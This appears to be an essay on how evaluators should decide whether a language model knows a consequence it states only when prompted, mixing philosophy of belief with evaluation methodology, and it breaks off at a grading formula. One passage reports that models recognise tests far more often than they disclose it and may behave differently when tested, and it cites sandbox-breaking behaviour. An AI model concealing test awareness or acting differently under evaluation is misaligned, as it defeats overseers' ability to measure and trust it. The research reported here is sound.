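# Deciding whether a language model knows a consequence it states only when prompted

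## The question and what is needed to follow it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing and then adapt it to answer questions. It can then state many facts about most subjects, including medicine, law and chemistry. Evaluators, who test models for developers, governments or buyers, report on what a model knows. This is often easy to decide, because the model gives the right answer however the question is worded, or never gives it. It is harder to decide when the answer depends on the wording.

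In an invented example, a model reliably states that drug A blocks a certain enzyme, a protein that breaks substances down in the body, and that only this enzyme clears drug B. From these two premises, a consequence follows: if a patient on a steady dose of B starts taking A, the level of B in the blood will rise, perhaps to a dangerous level. The word "only" matters because if the kidneys also removed B, blocking the enzyme might change little. When an evaluator mentions the enzyme and asks what happens if the patient adds A, the model answers that the level of B will rise. If the evaluator leaves out the enzyme, the model seldom says this. Instead, it describes what each drug is for and lists some side effects.

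Does the model know that the drugs interact? One could argue that it does, because it has both premises and draws the right conclusion with little help. But we wouldn't say that a pharmacist knew about the interaction if she saw the problem only after a colleague named the enzyme. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who works out an answer on request already knew it. The evaluator still has to write an attribution, which is the sentence in a report about what the model knows or does not know, and the report's readers will want it for some purpose.

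### What depends on the answer

One purpose is to find out whether a model has hazardous knowledge. Suppose the two premises concerned a toxin instead of a medicine. An answer that comes only after a hint would still count, because a malicious user can supply hints, try many wordings and keep the best reply. How much it counts depends on who could supply the hint. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. When Anthropic's own science fellows tried to design a harmful agent with the model's help, they had to rely on their expertise to write queries that drew out useful information. If only an expert would think of the hint, the answer is weaker evidence of danger to the public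 than if anybody might think of it. In the drug case, the cautious verdict is that the model knows the consequence, provided that a person with modest training would think of the enzyme or could run through a list of likely ones.

If the report is meant to say whether people can rely on the model for advice, the verdict on the drug case changes to no, because a patient who asks about two prescriptions will not name an enzyme. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios to assess, using either one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who worked with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse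 than participants without them. Part of the loss came from incomplete questions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message held only some of the needed information. Users also failed to take up some correct suggestions. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. But people will still leave things out, and an evaluator who tests only with complete, well-aimed prompts will not notice the effect.

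Reports also make claims about what a model knows of itself or its situation, especially whether it knows that it is being tested. Here the premises are features of the scene, such as an oddly convenient tool or an implausible user, and the consequence is that the scene is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures two kinds of evaluation awareness separately. Unprompted evaluation awareness is how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it may be in a test. Prompted evaluation awareness is how well it distinguishes tests from real use when asked. The two measures can rank models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, but the Opus version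 was slightly better at identifying tests when asked.

A later model shows the gap more clearly. Citing the institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy research group IAPS, reports that the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed any such awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. As in the drug case, the model answers correctly when asked and rarely raises the matter otherwise, but neither of the earlier verdicts applies here. Evaluators care about test awareness because a model that recognises tests may behave differently in them, and it could do so without saying anything. Silence is therefore poor evidence of ignorance, and a correct answer to a direct question is equally poor evidence that the recognition had any influence before the model was asked. The results show that the model can recognise a test, but leave open whether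 it uses that recognition. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) relays a finding that Anthropic's newest models voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. That finding concerns unprompted mentions, and leaves open whether these models are also better at recognising tests.

### How a model produces an answer

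A model handles text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without a technical background, gives the example of the words "The study found that". A model might give "participants" a probability of 8% and "women" 6%, with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens.

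Picking the next token at random, in proportion to such probabilities, is called sampling, and it is the main reason why the same prompt can bring different answers. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how much chance enters. If $p_i$ is the model's own probability for token $i$, the software draws from

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and "participants" comes up about 1.33 times as often as "women". The ratio grows to 1.78 at τ = 0.5 and shrinks to 1.15 at τ = 2. As τ approaches zero, the software takes the likeliest token every time. "Participants" then appears in every run, although the model gave it only 8%, so answers at temperature zero can be identical even when two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) traces another source of randomness, the small random shifts in token probabilities that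 arise when graphics processors repeat the same computation. These shifts can noticeably alter the text whenever the temperature is above zero. They affect short answers less than long ones, since fewer tokens can change.

A language model generates each token from the text before it, so the way a reply opens can determine the rest. Suppose the model's reply about drugs A and B happens to open with how the body breaks each of them down. It soon names the enzyme, which makes the consequence a likely continuation. If the reply opens with the illnesses the drugs treat, the enzyme may never come up. An evaluator can learn little from a single reply about which opening is typical.

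The drug case assumes closed-book questioning, in which the model answers without a search engine, database or other outside source. It has to answer from its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. If it had a search tool, it could look up the drug interaction, and the test would measure the search. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) is an early statement of the idea. Developers still test this way. Anthropic uses a closed-book benchmark of questions on 41 topics and grades each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The model can still use whatever the evaluator types into the prompt.

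Many current models also produce text before they answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, call all such text "thinking", whether the prompt asks for it ("think step by step") or training has built it in. Thinking helps with problems that need several steps, and it also helps with single facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that it raised the chance of at least one right answer in a set of attempts, for every model and dataset in the study. The token-by-token process suggests how this could work in the drug case. A model that first writes out what it has on A and on B may also write the enzyme's name, giving itself the hint that the evaluator supplied earlier. Turning thinking on does not guarantee this. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four models trained to reason, with and without an added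 instruction to think step by step, on two sets of closed-book questions. It concluded that such models do not do their best reasoning for recall by default.

That leaves the prompt. It asks for an answer, and it is also text from which the model computes one. Consider some ways to ask about the two drugs:

- "A patient on B is about to start A. Is there anything to watch for?" supplies no premise, though the question itself suggests that there may be something.
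- The same question with "Think about the enzyme that clears B" still states neither premise in full. It does pick out, from thousands of facts about the two drugs, the one that links them.
- "A blocks the enzyme that clears B. What follows?" hands over the premises and leaves only the inference.
- "Does A raise the level of B?" contains the consequence, and a model that tends to agree will get it right.

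Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) point out in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* that a model may give the right answer because it has inferred the missing consideration or because it defaults to the cautious option. A model that warns about every pair of drugs will be right about A and B. Earlier conversation is part of the prompt and can also contain hints. An evaluator who first checks both premises and then asks about the interaction in the same conversation has already named the enzyme.

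Along with the question and answer, the evaluator needs a record of the full conditions under which the model answered: the wording, the context, any hints, whether thinking was on, and how many attempts the model had.

### Two confusions

A prompt can supply knowledge that is easily mistaken for the model's. Bean and colleagues measured 94.9% when they gave the models case descriptions written by doctors, which already included the relevant symptoms. Anthropic's fellows put part of the useful knowledge into their queries. Neither result is wrong, but crediting the model alone would overstate what an ordinary user gets from it.

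The opposite mistake is to treat a failure to answer as ignorance. A model may refuse a question it could answer, so Anthropic took several of its scores on weapons-related tasks from an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards. A model may also try to answer and fail. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Given the passage leading up to a fact, the strongest models could complete the fact or answer a question about it in that context for 95–98% of the facts. When asked plain closed-book questions without thinking, the same models fell short on 25–33%. This second test was demanding, because a model had to answer four questions about each fact correctly in most attempts, and two of the four ran in the reverse direction (from the band's first venue to the band, for example, when the source goes from band to venue). Some of these failures were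 therefore only partial, and it would be badly wrong to list all of these facts as unknown to the models.

The Wikipedia test also shows how a remedy for one confusion can introduce the other. To show that the model had stored a fact, the researchers had to give it about a hundred words of text on average, and that text might have given the fact away. They therefore excluded passages that contained the answer or made it easy to guess. An evaluator of the drug case has the same problem on a smaller scale. The model appears to know the consequence only when the prompt names the enzyme, and the evaluator still has to find out how much of the answer came from the name.

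## Whether an answer worked out on request counts as knowledge

Suppose the evaluator finds that the enzyme's name only helped the model find the two premises, and that the model combined them itself. Producing an answer this way, without having it stored from training, is derivation. That leaves open whether the model already knew about the interaction before anyone asked, a question philosophers have debated about people since Plato.

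In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy to double the area of a square whose side is two. The boy first doubles the side, which gives an area of sixteen instead of eight. His next guess, a side of three, gives nine. Socrates then suggests the diagonal of the first square, and the boy agrees that a square on this line has the right area. Socrates concludes that the boy had the truth in him all along, because all the answers were his own. The logician Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, sees a tension here. If the boy already had the belief, the deduction was unnecessary, and yet Socrates used a deduction to bring him to a new state of mind. (It was also Socrates who brought up the diagonal, which is the kind of help an evaluator has to watch for.)

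Formal logic has the same problem. The standard model of belief works with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. A person believes a statement φ if φ is true in every world that her beliefs leave open:

$$s \models B\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad t \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } t \text{ with } sRt$$

Here $s$ is the world she is in, and $sRt$ means that her beliefs in $s$ leave world $t$ open. Suppose she believes φ and also believes that φ implies ψ. Both are true in every open world, so ψ is too, and therefore she believes ψ. Repeating this step shows that she believes everything that follows from her beliefs. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem that follows from them. Logicians call this result logical omniscience. It comes from closure, the principle that whoever knows something also knows what follows from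 it.

Under closure, the model would count as knowing the drug interaction, since it has both premises. But so would a model that never mentioned the interaction under any prompt, so closure can't help an evaluator distinguish the two. Parikh instead considers which statements a person agrees to when asked. He calls someone incomplete if they agree to the premises but not to what follows from them, and incoherent if they deny what follows. A model that has both premises and says that A cannot affect the level of B is therefore incoherent, while one that merely doesn't mention the interaction is at most incomplete.

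### Knowledge as ready availability

Someone explaining a person's behaviour may care only whether that person can use a piece of information quickly, not whether her mind already held it in explicit form. Elga and Rayo (2019) make this point in *Fragmentation and information access*, and credit Hartry Field with a similar one from 1978. They borrow a comparison from Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly may not care whether the seller keeps it in a warehouse or prints a copy when the order comes in. On this view, the drug model knows about the interaction if a suitable question promptly brings out the answer, whether the model derived that answer or recalled it.

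Ordinary talk about knowledge supports this to some extent. Most adults have known since childhood that 7 + 5 = 12, although they have thought of it only a few times. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, add that people know many truths of basic arithmetic that they have never considered. It is hard to see how each could have its own entry in memory. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that an AI system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, which would give it infinitely many beliefs. Either we stop ascribing such beliefs or we accept that some of them have no separate entry in memory.

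Parikh gives a small example in which availability works without trouble. Jill believes p, and believes that q and r are either both true or both false. So either all three statements are true, or only p is. If someone asks her about "p, and either q or not r", she checks both cases, finds the statement true in each, and agrees. She can settle any other combination of the three in the same way. She is logically omniscient within this small domain, but as Parikh remarks, she still has to do the calculation.

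The calculation soon becomes unmanageable with more statements, which raises the main objection. If an answer counts as known because the person could work it out, a good mathematician knows every theorem she could prove, including those that would take her a year. A language model allowed to think for hours would similarly count as knowing whatever it eventually finds. That seems to confuse knowing a lot with being good at finding things out.

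The natural reply is to count only easy inferences. Christopher Cherniak argued in the early 1980s that rationality requires a person to make some of the inferences open to her, but not all, and that how hard an inference is matters to whether we can expect it of her. The drug case would pass, because it takes one short step from two premises. It is difficult to draw the line by judging single steps, though, as Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show with a short proof. Let $q(A)$ be a person's confidence in statement $A$. If $A$ entails $B$, she should be at least as confident in $B$ as in $A$. (It would be silly to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.) Now take a chain of statements in which each obviously entails the next. If she respects every link, then

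$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_n), \quad\text{and therefore}\quad q(A_1) \le q(A_n)$$

If a single state of mind must respect every obvious entailment, it must also respect some difficult ones. Many proofs are chains of obvious entailments, and a state of mind that respects each step also respects the entailment from the first statement to the last, which may be far from obvious.

An evaluator could avoid this by limiting the total reasoning instead of each step, for example to one inference from the premises or to a thousand tokens of thinking. Someone then has to choose the limit, and a model may count as knowing the consequence under one choice but not under another.

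The computer scientists Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed a different restriction in the 1990s, called algorithmic knowledge. Each agent has some data $d$ and a procedure $A$ that answers questions from the data. The agent knows φ when

$$A(\varphi, d) = \text{“Yes”}$$

The procedure can also return "No" or "I don't know". It may return "Yes" for two premises and "I don't know" for their consequence, so the account does not imply that a system knows everything that follows from what it knows. The idea suits language models fairly well, because we can treat the parameters as the data and everything else about how the model runs, including the limit on thinking, as the procedure.

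In this bare form, however, a procedure that returns yes for every input counts as knowing everything, so the procedure must also be sound, meaning that it returns yes only for truths. A model that agrees with whatever a user proposes would be right about A and B but wrong about a drug C that doesn't affect the enzyme. Even with soundness, the account is limited because the procedure receives φ as its input, so someone else has already thought of the consequence and the model only has to check it. In the drug case, the model failed to come up with the interaction in the first place.

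### Holding a belief and being ready to form one

In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), Robert Audi argues against treating a ready answer as enough for belief. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A pharmacist who is asleep still believes that drug A blocks the enzyme. This is a dispositional belief, one she already holds and will recall when she needs it. If she has never connected the two drugs, she has only a disposition to believe that they interact, and she does not believe it until something triggers that disposition.

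On this account, the drug model did not know about the interaction, assuming that knowledge requires belief. We would say the same of the pharmacist, who learns something when her colleague names the enzyme. The account also gives the deduction in the *Meno* a role, since it led the boy, with help, to form a belief he had only been ready to form.

The distinction between having a belief and being ready to form it is harder to apply to a system that recomputes every answer. When the pharmacist sees the connection, she usually remembers it, and next week she can give the answer without reasoning through the enzyme again. A conversation doesn't change a model's fixed parameters, so the model has to derive the answer again for the next user who names the enzyme. Unless the developer adds a memory or trains the model on the conversation, it never moves from being ready to form the belief to having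 it.

Computing an answer on request does not show that a model has only dispositions to produce answers, and no beliefs of its own, between conversations. The model also recomputes the answers it has memorized. It produces "Paris is the capital of France" by the same token-by-token process as the drug interaction. If recomputing an answer were enough to show that the model did not hold it before, the model would not hold the two premises either, so the distinction between what it already knew and what it worked out has to rest on something else.

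Chalmers suggests where beliefs might be located in a neural network. Occurrent attitudes, the ones active at a given moment, would be in the activations, the temporary values the network computes while it runs. Dispositional attitudes would be in the weights. On this view, the two premises are in the weights, and the interaction is in the activations while the model is deriving it. This doesn't settle whether the interaction was also in the weights. The weights, together with the prompt and the sampling, determine everything the model says, so its readiness to derive an answer is in the weights as much as its stored answers are.

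How the model computes the answer could mark the line. If the model derives the interaction, changing one of the premises inside the model should change the answer, whereas a stored answer might stay the same. Chalmers describes a similar experiment, in which researchers altered one of a model's middle layers so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that it had been working out its travel advice from the location. The edit did not carry over to every prompt, though. When the prompt began with Rome and asked for its tower, the model did not name the Eiffel Tower. A test that relies on such edits may therefore miss cases where an answer does depend on the premises.

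### Information relative to a condition

Elga and Rayo's paper on information access begins with cases in which we predict someone's behaviour wrongly whether we say he knows something or not. Jack's neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack says at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he struggles and can't come up with it. If we say Jack believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, we should expect him to answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we should expect him to answer neither. Reversed questions, like those Calderon and colleagues put to language models, can reveal the same pattern.

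Elga and Rayo therefore say what information is accessible to someone relative to an elicitation condition. For a language model, this covers everything that the evaluator has to record along with the answer, from the wording to the number of attempts. An access table lists such conditions together with the information the subject can use in each. For the drug model it might begin like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information the model can use |
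|---|---|
| Question about what A does | A blocks the enzyme |
| Question about how the body clears B | Only this enzyme clears B |
| Question about adding A to B, without the enzyme's name | What each drug is for, some side effects |
| Question about adding A to B, with the enzyme's name | A raises the level of B |

The access table has no row for what the model knows regardless of condition. Elga and Rayo consider the suggestion that someone believes whatever she can access under at least one condition, but they do not endorse it, because they think the relation between a person's beliefs and her access table is too messy for such a simple rule.

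Elga and Rayo also discuss the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people have to think about this, although they know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might have replied that they already knew. According to Elga and Rayo, solving the puzzle makes information you had all along accessible for a new purpose. The same applies to two people with a crossword that shows four blanks followed by MT. One fills in DREA and the other gives up, but both would say yes if asked whether "dreamt" is a word that ends in "mt".

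That last question contains the word, much as the evaluator's hint names the enzyme. The two cases may not be equally good examples of having known all along. People say "I knew that" about "dreamt" because the ending is part of a spelling they learned. The pharmacist would probably not say it about the interaction, because working it out requires combining two facts from different places. But Elga and Rayo extend their account to deduction in their paper on logical omniscience. There, each row of the table has its own internally consistent set of probabilities, and different rows may conflict. A person can then respect each step of a long proof while she attends to it, without respecting the whole proof under any one condition.

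Elga and Rayo also answer Audi's kind of view, on which Jack might be said to have no belief about 23-H until he hears the name and then quickly acquires one. They ask what about Jack's mind beforehand explains why he acquires it so quickly. If the answer is "nothing", the account has left his memory out of his mental state. If he had a memory that was not yet a belief, the account must specify which memories he can recall under which conditions, which amounts to giving an access table. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the distinction between a memory and a readiness to infer is empty, only that anyone who draws it must still mention the conditions.

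A more practical objection is that if every wording gets its own row, the table only lists what the model did and explains nothing. Elga and Rayo reply that the conditions in the rows should be fine enough to account for as many of the subject's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to leave a reasonably systematic description. They refuse to base the rows on the subject's internal architecture, so two creatures that work quite differently, such as drinkers in their imagined cantina full of alien species, can share a row, as can a person and a language model.

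This procedure is rather vague, and two evaluators could divide the same prompts differently. But they can check whether a row such as "names the enzyme" is worth having by testing whether it predicts the model's answers to wordings they did not use to define it. If the model succeeds when the name is in the question but fails when it comes two sentences earlier, the row is too coarse.

Schwarz (2026), in *Logical omniscience*, finds models of this family too crude for another reason. On these models, people miss a consequence because the relevant facts are in separate fragments of the mind. Typically, though, people can combine two or three of the facts and act on the result, but fail when there are seven or eight. Schwarz's example is a chess move that allows checkmate in two. The player knows what every piece can do, so no step in an explanation of the checkmate would be new to him, yet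 he did not foresee it. Schwarz thinks the player has the information but has trouble retrieving it in the format the task needs. Retrieval can fail for many reasons, and Schwarz doubts that a tidy general model of it exists.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* raises a related objection from Bjerring and Tang. Suppose that, under the same condition, a person can see that one formula entails a second and that the second entails a third. Because Elga and Rayo make each row consistent, they have to credit her with seeing that the first entails the third, which she may well miss. The article instead explains her failure by the limits of processing. It uses the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's example of a machine that receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Their results together determine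 whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on this until someone adds a third component to combine them. A language model that has two premises but no connection between them clearly resembles this machine.

These criticisms weaken the theory of why access fails more than they weaken the table as a record. An evaluator can add rows for two premises and for eight, or for short and long thinking, and the table will show where the model stops succeeding, but not why. The article also offers a useful definition of access. A system has access to information, under a condition and for the purpose of some behaviour, if it is disposed to make that behaviour depend on the information, so that the behaviour would occur if the information held and would not occur otherwise. By this standard, a model that warns about every pair of drugs has no access to the interaction between A and B,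 since it would have given the same warning if A did not affect the enzyme.

### Between believing and not believing

Elga and Rayo index information to conditions, whereas Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, keeps the word "belief" and allows it to have unclear cases. On his account, to believe something is to match a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with the belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, offer one to a guest, and feel surprised if the fridge is empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and a person who has only some of them may be somewhere between believing and not believing.

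Several of Schwitzgebel's examples come close to the drug case. People often agree with a statement when they hear it but can't produce it in answer to an open question, or fail to act on it without a cue. Schwitzgebel gives the last names of college acquaintances as an example. An old telephone number comes easily at first, then with effort, then only with a prompt, and later perhaps only as a choice from a list. In another example, Ellen learned Spanish at school and accepts that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when she speaks of a man. If the word came to mind, she would give up the rule, but usually it doesn't. She has what she needs to see that the rule is false but hasn't made the connection.

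Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all of Ellen's dispositions, there is no further question about what she really believes. A short answer may still be enough for a particular purpose. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel compares belief to the stability of a computer that tends to crash only after a print job. The computer is stable enough for a child who wants to play games on a plane, but not for a friend who has to print a dissertation. Similarly, an evaluator worried about misuse and one concerned with patients reached different verdicts on the drug model. For a careful general description, Schwitzgebel would have both evaluators describe when the model gives the answer and when it does not.

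Applying this account to a model requires a change, because Schwitzgebel offers it as a description of when people have beliefs and gives conscious experience a central role. An evaluator can't check whether a model feels surprise, but she can check other parts of the stereotype, such as whether the model contradicts a user who says the two drugs are safe together or draws further conclusions from the drugs' interaction.

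Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, object that a profile of dispositions does not distinguish failures of storage from failures of access. They discuss an old university friend, Konstantin, whose name no longer comes to mind. They think that if a subtle prompt brings the name back, a representation of it is still somewhere in the brain, and that this further fact explains the pattern Schwitzgebel only describes. They treat other unclear cases differently. Ben reads that the bridge on his way to work has closed, but drives towards it the next morning anyway. He may hold two contradictory beliefs, or he may have been too tired to access the new one and fallen back on habit.

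The argument is convincing for Konstantin's name, because nobody could work out the name from other things they remember about him. It doesn't apply to the drug interaction, which a model with the two premises can work out. A correct answer after a prompt is therefore weaker evidence that the model had stored a consequence than that it had stored a bare fact. Moore and Botterill's distinction still matters to the evaluator, but she can't tell from prompting alone which side of it the model falls on.

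### The examinee who thinks she is guessing

Sometimes a person seems to know an answer that she can't knowingly recall. Rose and Schaffer retell a case that Colin Radford made well known in 1966. Kate has memorised the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for a history test. When she reaches the question, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics and her mind goes blank. She feels that she can only guess, and writes "1603", which is correct. Radford held that such a person knows the answer without believing it.

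Many people share the intuition. Rose and Schaffer report an earlier survey by Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel in which 87% of respondents said that Kate knew the date and only 37% said that she believed it. When Rose and Schaffer asked the same 35 people both questions, 18 said that she knew the date but did not believe it. They suspected that respondents took "believe" to mean a conscious thought. So they asked another group whether Kate still believed it, and explained that a person can believe something by having the information stored, even when she cannot retrieve it. Of these 46 people, 28 said that she both knew and believed it, and 9 said that she knew it but did not believe it.

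The new wording comes close to dictating the answer. Rose and Schaffer recognized this, and in a further version they left "believe" unexplained but first asked about a classmate who was sleeping through the test. Of 53 people, 25 said Kate had both knowledge and belief, and 10 said she had only knowledge. The samples are small, and the results are evidence about how people use "know" and "believe". Still, most respondents in the original version and both revised ones said that Kate knows, even though her mind was blank.

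Rose and Schaffer explain Kate's case as a masked disposition. A carefully packed glass does not break when struck, but it is still fragile. Kate's panic masks her disposition as the packing masks the glass's fragility, and a language model's trained refusals can mask an answer in the same way.

The drug model's failure to name the enzyme is different from Kate's case. Nothing interferes with the model when it answers the open question, and the trigger for the right answer hasn't occurred. Another difference is that Kate had learned the date. Radford says that she knows it because she remembers it, and she gets the answer right because she once learned it and it stuck. Her case is a good argument for saying that a model knows a stored answer it sometimes fails to recall, but it gives little support for saying that a model knows an answer it has never had and would have to derive.

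On Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's account, knowledge requires a clear capacity to access the right information, and belief also requires a tendency to use it consistently. The drug model might then know about the interaction without believing it. This sounds odd, and it is debatable whether a capacity that depends on a hint is clear enough. But the account distinguishes whether the model can reach the answer from whether it usually does, and both matter to the evaluator.

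### What the evaluator would have to measure

An evaluator who counts a readily available answer as knowledge has to decide in advance how strong a hint to give, how much reasoning to allow, and how many attempts to permit. She then counts how often the model states the consequence within those limits. If the test is about drug interactions, she also needs to include pairs of drugs that do not interact, because otherwise a model that always says yes would get every question right. She does not need to determine whether the model recalled the answer or derived it.

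Audi's distinction makes it most important to find out whether the model recalled the answer or derived it. Correct answers are little help, since recall and derivation can produce the same words. An evaluator would want to know whether the consequence appeared in the training text, and whether the model's answer changes when one of the premises does. For many models she has no access to the training text or the parameters, and may be unable to decide.

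To build an access table, she groups her prompts into conditions and runs each prompt many times, because replies are sampled and a single one may be unrepresentative. She then rewords the prompts to see whether the rows still hold. If the consequence needs more than two premises, she should also vary how many of them the prompt supplies, since Schwarz's chess player would do well if given most of the steps and badly if given none.

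On Schwitzgebel's account, an evaluator would look for unasked use, which is stating or acting on a consequence in a task that does not ask about it. She could have the model draft a discharge plan for a patient who takes drugs A and B and see whether it lowers the dose of B. How much a failure on this task matters depends on what her report is for. Whichever account she prefers, she has to rule out masks, such as a trained refusal, before she treats silence as a sign of ignorance.

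Records for an access table will usually also show whether an answer was readily available, provided that they include the hints, the length of thinking and the number of attempts. Audi's question needs separate experiments, which an evaluator may reasonably skip if readers want to know only what users will get from the model.

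## Choosing a definition of "knows" that can be tested

To test any account of knowledge, the evaluator has to turn it into questions, run them and count the answers. She chooses which questions to include. In the drug case, she might use prompts that name the enzyme, or only questions a patient would ask. She also decides whether the model must pass on every wording or just one, and how often it must answer correctly to pass. She might accept one right answer in ten attempts, or require nine.

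The simplest test is to ask the model one question, once. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) traces this test to a 2019 protocol under which a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". Many later studies adopted the protocol. But a model may write "Berlin" there and "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called", in which case the verdict depends on which sentence the evaluator picked.

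### Five definitions from epistemology

Fierro and colleagues looked to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, for a less arbitrary definition. They restated five definitions of knowledge for language models and surveyed 105 people about them. Roughly half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists.

| Knowledge is | Restated for a model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
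|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | The statement is true, and the model believes it and everything that follows from it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | The statement is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic notion with no simpler parts (Timothy Williamson) | The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
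| Belief that comes from intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | The statement is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that supports correct predictions (J. L. Austin) | The model probably believes the statement and its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

It wouldn't do for an evaluator to pick the winner of this poll.

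The respondents read an invented scenario in which a scientist proves that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated one-sentence statements of what it means to know this. The statement for Sartwell's definition left out the part about consequences, and Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" led some people to rate Austin's lower. Among the philosophers, 54% said that language models currently have no knowledge and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said that they have none and 34% said that they do.

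The most popular definition is also among the hardest to test. Fierro and colleagues say that how to check a model for intellectual virtue is an open question. To test for justification, they suggest finding training text that states the fact, or checking each step of the model's explanation. They advise against the "knowledge bank" definition because, on its plainest reading, a model would know whatever it says. Only Sartwell's and Austin's definitions deal with consequences.

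### Why the consequences have to be limited

Sartwell holds that no belief stands alone, so his definition has closure built in. Write $B\varphi$ for "the model believes φ", meaning that it has high confidence in φ compared with the alternatives. To know a true statement φ, the model must meet three conditions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{(1)}\quad B\varphi \\
&\text{(2)}\quad B\psi \ \text{ for every } \psi \text{ such that } \varphi \Rightarrow \psi \\
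&\text{(3)}\quad \text{there is no } \psi \text{ such that } B\psi \text{ and } \psi \Rightarrow \neg\varphi
\end{aligned}
$$

This has an odd result in the drug case. Let φ be the conjunction of the two premises. The interaction follows from φ, so a model that doesn't believe in the interaction doesn't know φ, even if it states both premises perfectly. Most evaluators would rather report that the model knows the premises but not the consequence. The definition also doesn't specify which elicited behavior to count. The model is confident of the interaction when the prompt names the enzyme but rarely mentions it otherwise.

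No model or person could meet condition (2), because it requires logical omniscience. A test could show that a model fails the condition, but not that the model meets it, because the list of consequences is infinite.

Fierro and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, said that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so on Sartwell's definition the model doesn't know that they are. It does know this on Nozick's definition, because it gave a sound explanation when asked, and on Austin's, because mammals very rarely lay eggs. Sartwell's definition seems too strict here, because people who say that mammals don't lay eggs usually mean it as a rule with exceptions, and the model's own explanation mentions mammals that lay eggs.

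Austin's definition replaces "every" with "probably" and counts only relevant consequences. Fierro and colleagues suggest a threshold of, say, 0.95:

$$P(B\psi \mid \varphi \Rightarrow \psi) > 0.95$$

An evaluator can test this on a random sample of consequences, but the sample has to be fairly large. A model that believed exactly 95% of the consequences would still get all 59 right in a random sample of 59 about one time in twenty.

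It remains open whether a consequence should be relevant to the original statement or to some task. Researchers who edit facts in models tend to use the first reading. After changing the football team that a model gives for Lionel Messi, they check related facts within two steps, such as his league and country. For a report on medical advice, the task is a better guide, which makes the dose of B and the signs of an overdose relevant, but not whether mice have the same enzyme. Someone still has to list the relevant consequences, and if she does so after seeing the model's answers, she can choose them to get almost any verdict she likes.

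### Encoding a fact and knowing it

Calderon and colleagues test single facts instead of consequences, and they fix all three choices precisely. They start from a grade for each question $q$:

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

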